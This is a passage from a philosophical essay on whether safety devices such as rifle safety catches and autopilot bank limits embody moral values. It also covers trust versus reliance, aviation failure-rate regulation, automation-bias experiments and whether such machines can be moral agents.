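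Klenk's account has its own problems. It attributes moral value to the cheap spring that happens to prevent accidents, which seems more like luck than value. It also attributes value to too many objects, since almost any object lets someone do something good. A hunter could use his rifle as a splint for a broken leg, for example. The natural reply is to count only what a device lets ordinary people do in ordinary circumstances, but then someone has to decide what is ordinary.

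Preventive devices also fit Klenk's account awkwardly. A rifle's safety is meant to prevent a shot, but in Klenk's terms we have to say that it enables people to carry a loaded rifle through a hedge. That is true, but it describes only the hunter's benefit. His companion benefits because the rifle does not fire, without doing anything herself.

Klenk's account is more useful to someone deciding which rifle to buy, because the buyer needs to know what the safety catch will do. Van de Poel and Kroes better explain why people thank a designer for a good safety but would not thank the supplier of the cheap spring.

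### Safeties fitted to avoid lawsuits

A company can fit a safety to a rifle because its managers care about hunters, because buyers ask for one, because a law requires it, or because its lawyers are worried. The engineers might produce the same drawing in all four cases.

Suppose a company fits a safety catch to its rifles only to avoid lawsuits over accidental shots. On Klenk's account the motive makes no difference, because the catch works the same way. Van de Poel and Kroes require that someone designed the catch for safety, but at a minimum this means only that someone tried to give it the capacity to serve that value. To avoid the lawsuits, the company has to prevent accidental shots, and that is the engineer's task. Her work meets the requirement even though her employer's motive is legal, so the catch embodies safety.

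Whether the lawyers' safety catch embodies concern for life depends on what that phrase means. If concern is an attitude, no catch has it, even if its designer cared deeply about life. If the phrase means only that the catch protects life and that someone designed it to do so, the lawyers' catch embodies concern for life.

The motive starts to matter when avoiding blame and avoiding deaths require different actions. A warning stamped on the barrel may help a company in court even if no hunter reads it. A company may also be slow to improve an old safety, because the improvement could look like an admission that the old one was dangerous. In these cases the engineers are no longer designing for safety, so the second condition is not met, and the device also fails to protect people.

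Regulation makes it harder to say who a device's designer is. A gunmaker that thinks magazine disconnects are a bad idea may still have fitted one to sell a new pistol in California. Its engineers made the disconnect work, but it was the legislature that wanted to prevent the accidents it guards against. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that the intentions that count are those of a device's designers, and for a heavily regulated product the designers probably have to include the people who wrote the rules.

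### Whether passenger comfort is a moral value

A moral value is easier to see in a rifle safety than in an autopilot that turns gently. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* (2018), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, separates moral values such as autonomy, equality and privacy from functional ones such as user-friendliness. It also lists physical welfare among the values that designers of computer systems have thought important enough to build in. Comfort is at least closely related to physical welfare, though it might seem to belong with user-friendliness.

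Comfort is arguably a commercial value because airlines sell it. Many passengers happily give it up for a cheaper ticket, and nobody thinks an airline wrongs them by selling narrow seats at a low price.

Airlines have a commercial reason to provide comfort, but comfort is also a final value for passengers, who want it for its own sake. Passengers cannot bargain over turns as they can over seats, because no airline offers a cheaper ticket with 45-degree banks, and once the doors are closed they have to accept how the plane is flown. An engineer who made every turn rough because he could not be bothered to add a limit would be treating them badly, though not very badly.

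There is also no sharp line between discomfort and harm. A turn that is unpleasant for a healthy, seated person may hurt someone who has just had surgery, or knock over a flight attendant carrying hot coffee. The US rule on autopilots puts "some physical discomfort" and non-fatal injuries on a single scale. So comfort is best seen as a moral value of low weight, enough to justify a slightly wider turn in open sky but far from enough to justify a greater risk to someone's life.

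### From a value to a number

Designers who want to build in values deliberately can use value-sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues began to develop for computer systems in the 1990s. Van de Poel's lecture slides, *Ethics and technology 2.0* (2015), contrast this method with an older ethics of technology that studied the social effects of technology and paid little attention to how engineers develop it.

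Umbrello (2018), in *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents*, describes three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and revise throughout a project. In the conceptual kind, they ask whom the product will affect and which values are at stake. In the empirical kind, they study what those people want and how they behave. In the technical kind, they study how the product's features help or hinder those values.

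For a bank limit, the conceptual work would begin by listing the people it affects. Passengers and cabin crew are direct stakeholders, because they are on board. Indirect stakeholders include controllers, who have to keep a larger area clear for a wider turn, and people who live beneath it. The empirical work would include ride-comfort studies like the questionnaires Richards and Jacobson gave to airline passengers. The technical work would include checking whether a gentle turn still fits inside a holding pattern.

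Van de Poel has described the steps from a value to a number as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a rule about what people should do or avoid for the sake of the value, and a requirement is something an engineer can build and test.

Suppose the value is passengers' comfort. A first norm might be that turns should not disturb people who are sitting, walking or drinking coffee. This is too vague to test, so the designers specify that nobody should feel more than a certain percentage heavier in a turn. This sets the maximum load factor, n. Since n = 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle, the steepest bank they can allow is φ = arccos(1/n).

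| Most extra weight the norm allows | Bank limit | Radius of a turn at 250 knots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 per cent | About 18° | 5.2 km |
| 10 per cent | About 25° | 3.6 km |
| 15 per cent | About 30° | 2.9 km |

The requirement follows from the norm by trigonometry, but no comparable calculation leads from comfort to the 10 per cent figure, which also depends on how much a wider turn matters to everyone else.

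The hierarchy can also be read in the other direction. Someone who finds a 25-degree limit in an autopilot can ask what it is for, and then what that is for, until they reach something worth having for its own sake. This partly answers Pitt's question about the blueprint. The number may serve two values, comfort and safety, without itself being a value, but designers who write down their reasons leave a record that connects it to both.

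### Whose values designers choose

In value-sensitive design, designers consider everyone a product affects, including people who never use it. Umbrello considers this an advantage over methods that neglect groups whose needs the majority does not share. Companies do not have to use such a method, though. An early list of indirect stakeholders at Uber would have included pedestrians.

Making the list does not settle whose wishes should prevail. Friedman answers that some values are universal, even if cultures express them differently. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* considers this contentious and argues that the method lacks a sufficient basis for deciding which moral values to build in. It recommends what the philosopher Mark Johnson calls moral imagination, which includes trying to understand traditions other than one's own. This is sensible advice, but a design team that follows it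 still won't know whether to set the limit at 18 or 25 degrees.

Values can also change after a design is finished. *Value Change and Technological Design*, by Van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, points out that most design methods fix the relevant values at one point in the process, and that sustainability was not always a consideration in energy technology. Rifles and airliners stay in use for decades, so a hunter using his grandfather's rifle has whatever protection a gunmaker thought sufficient two generations ago.

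Designers can also leave people out without meaning to. Miller gives the example of early colour film, which reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly. The standard card for checking print colours showed a white woman, so the laboratories had no reason to notice the problem. Comfort research has a milder version of this problem. A questionnaire handed out during a flight reaches only people willing and able to fly, so it misses anyone who stays at home because the motion makes them ill.

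Latour noticed something similar about doors. A strong spring shuts a door reliably but can slam it in a visitor's face, so manufacturers made hydraulic closers that shut it slowly. A visitor has to push hard to open such a door, because the push stores the energy that later closes it. Most adults hardly notice the effort, but small children and frail old people may be unable to get in.

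## Whether built-in limits make a machine trustworthy

A rifle safety designed to protect people may still fail, so a hunter who accepts that the safety embodies a moral value needs another reason to count on it. Philosophers disagree about whether a good enough reason would make the safety trustworthy or only reliable.

### Trust, reliance and betrayal

Much of the debate goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. In her account, to trust someone is to rely on that person's goodwill, whereas people can also rely on someone's habits, fear or desire for profit. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his routine as a clock, might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep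 to his routine for their sake.

This suggests that we can test a machine by asking whether it makes sense to feel betrayed when it fails, or only disappointed. If a hunter's safety slips and his rifle fires into the ground, he may be angry at the catch, but it would be odd for him to feel betrayed by it. If he then learns that the gunmaker knew about the fault, he can reasonably feel betrayed by the gunmaker. Merle Walker, who designed the trigger of the Remington 700, told CNBC in 2010 that he had proposed a safer version in 1948, at a cost of 5.5 cents a gun. An owner shot by his own rifle because of dirt in the mechanism would probably feel betrayed by Remington on learning this.

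An autopilot that disconnects is a less obvious case, because its designers often intended it to disconnect. When its speed readings disagree, it sounds an alarm and hands control to the pilots. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked the speed sensors over the Atlantic. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A co-pilot who had walked out of the cockpit then would have betrayed everyone on board. Nobody says this of the autopilot, and the victims' relatives pursued Air France and Airbus through the French courts.

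*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) applies the same test to robots and concludes that people can rely on them but not trust them. On its account, betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. Baier's broader account of trust, in which the person who trusts is vulnerable to a lack of goodwill as well as to ill will, fits gunmakers better. Customers could feel betrayed by a company that never bothered to test its safety catch, even though it did not intend to hurt anyone.

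### Whether anyone can trust a device

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, many philosophers of trust hold that people can rely on a chair or the weather but cannot trust it. Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "one can only trust things that have wills". A rifle safety has no will, so on this view a hunter can rely on it but not trust it.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Some writers drop the extra factor and define trust as a rational expectation that something will perform well. Under that definition, it is easy to trust an autopilot. But Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes argued in 2010 that a mere prediction cannot explain why people feel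 betrayed when trust goes wrong. They concluded that any workable idea of trustworthy technology would have to differ greatly from trustworthiness in people. An engineer can still call an autopilot trustworthy in the limited sense that there is good evidence it will do its job, but the word becomes misleading if passengers take it to mean that the autopilot wishes them well.

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, went further and defended direct trust in devices. People get angry at a car that won't start, and he thinks a failed prediction can't explain this, because it should cause puzzlement, not anger. He argues that people feel entitled to have the car start because that is what it is for. Someone who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but anger makes some sense if a vending machine rejects the same coin, because a coin is supposed to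 work as money.

Nickel has identified a real attitude, and a hunter surely has it towards his safety catch. It is less clear whether this attitude counts as trust. Nickel admits that it does not by itself justify blame or a feeling of betrayal, the reactions that made trust seem different from reliance. In a later chapter, *Trust in engineering*, he also grants that when a driver counts on a bridge to hold, calling this trust arguably explains nothing more.

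The remaining position is that trust in a device is really trust in the people behind it. In a 2011 paper, Nickel objects that a driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and no employee of the car company makes it fire that morning, so the driver must be trusting the car to do it.

The objection is right about the ignition but doesn't refute most of the position. A hunter relies on the catch to hold the trigger, and on people at the factory to have tested it and to warn him if they find a fault. Because people can test and warn with or without goodwill, he can trust the gunmaker as well as rely on the catch. Nickel's later chapter takes a similar view, describing engineers as "standing behind" the devices that users rely on directly.

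Trusting a machine may mean trusting a great many people. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, much of the blame fell on one consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. Nickel contrasts this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the collapse of a motorway bridge in Genoa, after which people lost trust in companies and government inspectors as well. An airline passenger depends on the aircraft's manufacturer, its suppliers, the airline's mechanics and the regulator, and could not name anyone at most of them. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) argues that trustworthiness belongs to the whole network of people and devices, not to the device alone.

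Durán and Pozzi raise a problem for the view that all trust in a machine is trust in its makers. The makers of a system that learns may not be able to foresee what it will do. Rifle safeties don't learn, so for them the view is about as strong as it can be.

### Monitoring and margins

Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, asks when it is reasonable to rely on a machine, whether or not it has goodwill. The paper treats trust as a property of reliance. Someone who relies on a machine and puts little effort into checking it trusts it highly. By this measure, a pilot who glances at the autopilot every few minutes trusts it more than one who stares at it, and neither pilot has to believe that the autopilot cares. This definition lets researchers measure trust in experiments, but it also means that a person can easily trust a machine too much.

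Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that a high success rate is not enough. His example is a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but, because of a design flaw, very nearly fails on every jump. He calls it reliable but unsafe, because it could easily have failed even when it opened. He thinks this is why skydivers carry a reserve.

The parachute example is less clear than it looks, because a skydiver could reject a parachute that fails once in 100 jumps on the probability alone. Probability also explains why skydivers carry a reserve. If two parachutes each fail once in 100 jumps, independently, both fail once in 10,000. But Pritchard's point about narrow escapes applies well to rifle safeties. Suppose two catches have never failed in testing, but one holds the sear by a much thinner edge than the other. The thin edge can take less wear before the rifle fires,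 so a good engineer would examine the edge as well as the test record.

Most users cannot examine the limits built into a machine. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) argues that sound inductive evidence can justify trusting an AI system that nobody can explain. If so, a passenger who knows nothing about autopilots should also be justified in trusting one, provided that somebody has collected a reliable record of its performance.

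### How aviation regulators set failure targets

Airliner manufacturers have to show that failures are rarer the more harm they could do. Engineers list the ways a system could fail, rate the severity of each result, and then demonstrate that its probability is low enough. The usual ceilings for large aircraft are averages per flight hour:

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
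| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years of continuous flight |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |

The European rules also require designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, as the training firm Sassofia (2024) explains. A manufacturer therefore cannot rely on one component, however good, to keep an aircraft safe. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) adds that designers usually need two or more protective techniques. The older European text, JAR-25's *AMJ 25.1309*, lists redundancy as one of these techniques, with examples such as a second engine or hydraulic system.

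Redundancy protects a machine only to the extent that its parts fail independently. If one flight-control channel fails with probability p in an hour, two independent channels both fail with probability p². At p = 10⁻⁵, that is 10⁻¹⁰, below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as a flooded equipment bay, the probability of losing both is about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷. That is 1,000 times higher than if the channels were independent, and 100 times the limit.

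Airbus tried to reduce such shared causes on the A320 by using two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, with separately written software. But separate teams can still make the same mistake. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

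Regulators rely on tests as well as calculations. Manufacturers test parts, simulate failures and fly prototypes before the FAA or its European counterpart certifies an aircraft design. After an accident, an agency such as the NTSB, which is separate from the FAA, looks for the cause and recommends changes. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics* (2019), want robots to carry an equivalent of the flight recorder, because investigators cannot fix a fault or hold anyone accountable without knowing why a machine acted as it did.

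### What one in a billion leaves out

The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures began as a rough division of accident statistics. Serious accidents had been occurring about once per million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

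According to Sassofia, European guidance calls such a failure "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. That expectation applies to each failure condition separately. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours. Over that time, one condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring, but 100 conditions at the limit would cause nine fatal accidents on average. Real designs do better partly because many conditions are much less likely than the limit allows.

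No manufacturer can fly enough hours to confirm the figure. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, it would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 years for a fleet flying three million hours a year. Engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of components, so the result depends on whether they have thought of every combination of failures. The FAA's current *AC 25.1309-1B* has a section on justifying the assumptions and data behind these analyses.

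The calculation mostly leaves out human mistakes. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) defines an error as a mistake in areas such as specification, design, production or maintenance. Unlike a worn bearing, a programmer's misunderstanding has no failure rate, so regulators don't assign software a probability of failure. Instead, they require more rigorous development and testing the more severe its failure would be. An autopilot can therefore meet every numerical target and still contain a badly chosen rule, as the Warsaw landing showed for the A320's ground logic.

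A dive like the one on Qantas flight 72, an A330, happened once in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is below the limit for a hazardous failure but 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one, so whether the record was acceptable depended on how severe the engineers judged such a dive to be.

Severity ratings can be badly wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could lower the nose automatically. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major". Its engineers had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The company let MCAS act on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false readings contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Regulators rely on manufacturers for much of their evidence, so even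 demanding checks depend on some honesty from those manufacturers.

### Who oversees gun design in the United States

No federal agency certifies the design of rifle safeties made in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order recalls of toasters and toys but not guns, because Congress excluded firearms from its authority when it created the agency in 1972 and tightened the exclusion in 1976. The CPSC does oversee gun safes, and in 2023 it announced a recall of about 61,000 fingerprint-operated safes after a 12-year-old boy was killed by a gun taken from one.

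The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses gunmakers and dealers, but it sets no general safety standard for American-made guns and cannot recall defective ones. Imported pistols, however, must score enough points on an ATF form that gives credit for features such as a firing-pin block or a loaded-chamber indicator. American factories can sell pistols in the United States without any of these features.

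| | Airliner autopilot | Rifle safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal approval of the design before sale | Yes, from the FAA | None |
| Maximum failure rate | Set by severity | None in federal law |
| Power to order repairs | FAA | No federal safety agency |
| Investigation of accidents for design faults | NTSB | None routinely; lawyers' experts in some cases |

Other bodies fill part of the gap. The Sporting Arms and Ammunition Manufacturers' Institute publishes voluntary standards, including drop tests. California requires most handguns sold by dealers, but not rifles, to pass a firing test and a drop from about a metre onto concrete. Gun owners can also sue. A 2005 federal law protects gunmakers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but it still allows claims over design defects unless someone fired the gun deliberately in a crime.

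Lawsuits are a poor substitute for an inspector because they usually begin after somebody has been hurt, and a settlement can end one without establishing what was wrong, as happened with the Remington 700. Many American rifle safeties are simple, robust and made by careful companies, but without public approval, a buyer has to depend more on the maker's reputation.

### Two identical autopilots

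Suppose two companies build the same autopilot, down to the last line of code and the last solder joint. The first company's engineers care about passengers. The second company's managers think only about lawsuits. If the autopilots receive the same maintenance and fly in the same conditions, they are equally likely to fail. In the notation of probability,

P(failure | design, motive) = P(failure | design).

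Once the design is fully known, the designers' motive adds no information. Winfield and colleagues say that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. That may fairly explain where the robot's behaviour came from, but here the same behaviour came from intentions that were not especially good.

Neither passengers nor regulators ever know the design fully, though. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and a reviewer reads only some of the documents. Knowing that a company cares gives some reason to expect that its engineers also carefully checked what nobody would inspect. This evidence is modest, because engineers who care can still be incompetent, and managers may pay for excellent testing out of fear. Pritchard describes a slapdash tax adviser whose work is good because his boss audits it. A client can sensibly rely on him without trusting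 him, as long as the audits continue.

The two companies are also likely to act differently after the sale. If both discover a rare fault that no accident has yet exposed, the company that cares about pilots will warn the airlines. The company that fears lawsuits may do so too, if its lawyers think hiding the fault would be worse in court, or it may keep quiet. Its fear also lasts only as long as it can be sued. In the US, a 1994 law ends most claims against the makers of small private aircraft 18 years after delivery, and many of those aircraft fly for much longer. A company that cares about pilots still has a reason to warn the owner of a 30-year-old aeroplane.

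Baier allows that self-interest and goodwill can coexist. Her shopkeeper takes precautions against poisoned food to protect his profits, and his customers can also trust him not to want them harmed, at least while his goodwill doesn't reduce those profits. Most aircraft manufacturers are probably like the shopkeeper. The hard cases are those in which a repair is expensive and the defect is unlikely to be discovered.

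Goodwill has its own risks. Baier gives the example of a well-meaning babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and repaints it, which goes beyond what the parents entrusted to her. Similarly, an engineer who adds a protective function but doesn't tell the pilots, so as not to burden them, makes a decision that they might need to make themselves.

The origin of a limit therefore affects whether people should trust the machine's makers, and it can be evidence about parts of the machine that nobody has checked. But it does not make a given autopilot less likely to fail. An airline choosing between the two should treat the test results as equal and ask how each company has handled past faults.

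### How well confidence tracks reliability

Good evidence helps only if it affects what people do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a psychology review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues, distinguishes trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, each of which can exist without the others. For example, a pilot may say she doubts a warning system and still obey it.

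In a 1993 study, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how closely 24 volunteers watched an automated system. The volunteers steered a marker and managed fuel on a screen while the system looked for engine faults, and they had to catch any it missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they noticed about 33 per cent of its misses. When it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes, they noticed about 82 per cent. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine display did well, so much of the problem came from having other tasks to do, as pilots normally have.

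Automation can also make people ignore good instruments. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students performed a simplified flying task with gauges that were always correct. Half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

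Mosier and her colleagues had found similar errors among professional airline pilots in a simulator, so the students' errors may not be due only to having little at stake in a laboratory. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut the engine down, although no other instrument indicated a fire. The pilots said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine. About two-thirds also remembered seeing another sign of fire that had not been there.

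People also sometimes keep relying on a machine after seeing it fail. Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an exit, including the half who had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. The study was small, and some participants may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm.

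People also often rely on machines too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. People seem to overlook a machine's failures when they are busy and overreact to the failures they notice.

Calling a machine trustworthy may encourage the confusion that Baier's distinction was meant to prevent. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy had 478 people read guidelines online for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The wording did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but those who read about "trustworthy" AI rated the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

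Training can help to some extent. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, people who had seen an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during practice checked its later diagnoses more carefully, though still not completely. Airlines can arrange such practice in simulators. Hunters rarely get such practice because they almost never see a rifle safety fail. A hunter who has carried the same rifle for 40 years without an accident may feel sure of its safety catch, even if nothing has ever pressed the trigger while the catch was on.

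## Whether a machine with built-in values is a moral agent

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. Hardly anyone thinks that a rifle's safety catch or an autopilot is one. A hunter may have good reason to rely on the safety catch, but he will not praise it for doing the right thing if it saves his friend's life. Philosophers disagree about why such devices are not moral agents. Some of their explanations would rule out every possible machine, while others rule out only simple ones.

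### According to ethics and from ethics

Moor's contrast between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics resembles one Immanuel Kant drew in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. The shopkeeper is honest because a good reputation brings in business. Kant held that such conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because the man does not act from duty. His honesty also depends on luck, since he would have no reason to be honest if he could profitably cheat children without anyone finding out.

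A rifle safety and an autopilot usually act according to ethics, in that they do what a considerate person would want them to do. But they lack even the selfish motive of Kant's shopkeeper, who wants money and understands what a fair price is. A steel catch has no wants or understanding. Kant also wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its idea of a law. An autopilot follows its bank limit with no idea that it ought to turn gently.

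The devices' good behavior also depends on luck. The A320's software acted in accordance with ethics only in situations that matched its designers' assumptions, and the situation in the Warsaw accident did not match them.

### The reversal test

One way to check whether a machine acts from ethics is to reverse its designers' aim and see what changes inside the machine. Suppose a malicious engineer wants an autopilot to make passengers ill. Vertical motion that repeats every five or six seconds is especially sickening, so he programs the aircraft to rise and sink in that rhythm. The autopilot compares the actual height with the commanded height and moves the elevators to correct the difference, just as it does when levelling off gently. If the aircraft moves 1.2 metres above and below its path every five seconds, the load changes by slightly less than 0.2 g, so a comfort limit of 0.2 g would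 not prevent the motion.

The kind and cruel versions of the autopilot contain different commands, but neither contains anything about nausea. Similarly, a rifle's safety catch blocks the trigger in the same way whether it is set to prevent an accident or wedged in the "safe" position by a saboteur so that the owner cannot defend himself.

The test still separates human pilots from the autopilot, even though a kind pilot and a cruel one have much the same kind of brain. The two pilots differ in how they think about the passengers: the kind pilot treats their nausea as a reason to fly gently, while the cruel one treats it as a reason to rock the plane. The autopilot has no attitude toward the passengers that could be reversed in this way.

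A more advanced autopilot might predict each passenger's nausea and choose the path that causes the least. Changing a single minus sign would make it choose the path that causes the most. Although this machine represents something morally important, it would minimise fuel use in the same way if its designers programmed it to, so representing a moral consideration is not the same as caring about it.

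### What moral agency might require

Representing moral considerations is probably the easiest requirement for a machine to meet, but neither the rifle safety nor an ordinary autopilot meets it. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, doubt that meeting it would be enough. In their view, a machine that is given a table of values for possible outcomes and picks the action with the highest value is no more a utilitarian, someone who tries to produce the most overall good, than a calculator is. A person who is trying to apply the principle can still be a utilitarian even if they are very bad at the calculations.

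A stricter requirement is the ability to respond to reasons. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines a robot that offers to carry a person's heavy shopping. The person's struggle gives a human passer-by a reason to help, but it only triggers an instruction in the robot. Véliz points out that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. Similarly, a passenger who has just had surgery can ask a human pilot to fly gently, but the autopilot will not change its turns unless someone changes its settings.

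Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), sets a lower standard for responding to moral reasons, one that even insects can meet to some degree. Moral agency requires an adequate response, and responses can differ in how many kinds of moral reason they cover and how precisely they track each one. An autopilot would do badly on both, since it serves at most passengers' comfort and applies its comfort limits even when there are no passengers.

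Another proposed requirement is the ability to do otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with built-in limits because they work by removing options, and a more effective limit leaves the device less freedom. A working safety cannot let the trigger move while it is on, and a working autopilot cannot command more bank than its limit allows.

Moor doubts that ethical behaviour requires free will. He suggests that people need it to overcome temptation and self-interest, and that designers could build robots to resist both. This explains how a machine could behave well without free will, but not why anyone should give it moral credit. Many philosophers think that free will is compatible with determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. On one such account, a person acts freely if she would have responded to a good reason to act differently. By that standard, the autopilot's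 deterministic program would not disqualify it, but its inability to respond to reasons does.

Moor also questions whether ethics requires consciousness, since a chess computer plays well without it. He thinks what matters is that a machine gets the right information and processes it well. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a chess move is equally good whoever makes it, while an apology is worth much less from someone who feels no regret.

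Véliz argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, because otherwise it cannot understand what hurting someone means. She cites psychopaths as evidence that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency, since some are highly intelligent but feel no guilt or sympathy. If she is right, Moor's explicit ethical agents, which reason about ethics without necessarily being conscious, are impossible.

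Gudmunsen disagrees, arguing that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency because people can competently judge whether a non-human is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. But whether something belongs to a category can depend on a fact that nobody can check. A painting may be a genuine Vermeer even if no expert can prove it, and people may be judging moral agency on incomplete evidence. The dispute matters little for the rifle safety and the autopilot, which also fail the other requirements.

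Finally, a moral agent should be answerable, meaning that others can ask it to justify its conduct and blame it if it has no good justification. Moor suggests that people could hold a robot causally responsible and repair or reprogram it. Véliz replies that punishing a robot would only be for show, because locking it up takes away nothing it values. Repairing an autopilot is sensible maintenance, but it does not involve blaming the autopilot.

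Moor also proposes testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues warn that a machine could give plausible ethical reasons unrelated to what caused its behaviour. People sometimes do this too, but investigators need to know the real cause to prevent further accidents.

### Johnson's case for moral entities

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that computers are part of the moral world but are not moral agents. She finds that computers meet all but the first of the five conditions for action in the standard philosophical account. The table applies the same conditions to the two devices.

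| Condition | Rifle safety | Autopilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has mental states, including an intention to act | No | No |
| It does something outwardly | Barely; it stays where the shooter put it | Yes, it moves the control surfaces |
| Its internal state causes what it does | No; the shooter's thumb sets its position | Yes |
| What it does has an effect | Yes, the trigger cannot move | Yes, the aircraft turns |
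| The effect can help or harm someone | Yes | Yes |

Johnson puts most weight on the intention to act, which she thinks comes from freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both have a gun within reach. John forms the intention to shoot her and does so, while Jack does not. Johnson thinks only their freedom explains the difference, though she admits this makes freedom somewhat mysterious.

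Some computers also behave in ways that their inputs do not fully determine. Johnson replies that nobody can know whether this resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a good reason to doubt that computers are moral agents, but it does not support her stronger conclusion that they can never be, because the same uncertainty prevents anyone from ruling it out.

Johnson's positive claim, that computers are moral entities, is more persuasive. She imagines a child stepping on a landmine years after a war. No one is operating the mine when it explodes, but it differs morally from a falling rock because somebody designed it to explode under pressure and soldiers buried it there. She concludes that the designer, the user and the device act together, and that people should evaluate all three. The three can also act together to prevent harm, as with a rifle safety. The gunmaker designs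 the catch, the hunter switches it on, and the catch keeps the trigger from moving when a branch presses it.

Brey (2014) proposes a similar alternative to calling devices agents. He calls them "moral factors", meaning parts of a network of people and things that have moral implications. Under either description, a device can embody a value without deserving credit for it.

### Morality without a mind

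The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders think that moral agents do not need minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three criteria for being an agent:

- It is interactive, so it responds to its surroundings and can affect them.
- It is autonomous, so it can change its state without an outside stimulus.
- It is adaptable, so it can change the rules by which it changes state.

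Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can do good or harm. They illustrate this with two carers, one human and one artificial, whom an observer knows only by their behaviour. One cures a patient and the other kills one. Since the observer cannot tell which carer is human, they conclude that both are moral agents.

Whether something meets the criteria for agency depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. One example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes in the early 1960s. Each box stood for a position on the board and held coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator chose each move by drawing a bead at random, then removed beads for moves that had led to a loss and added beads for moves that had led to a win. Menace adapts from the viewpoint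 of someone watching many games, but someone who can see the boxes and the instructions sees it follow one fixed rule throughout, so at that level it is not an agent.

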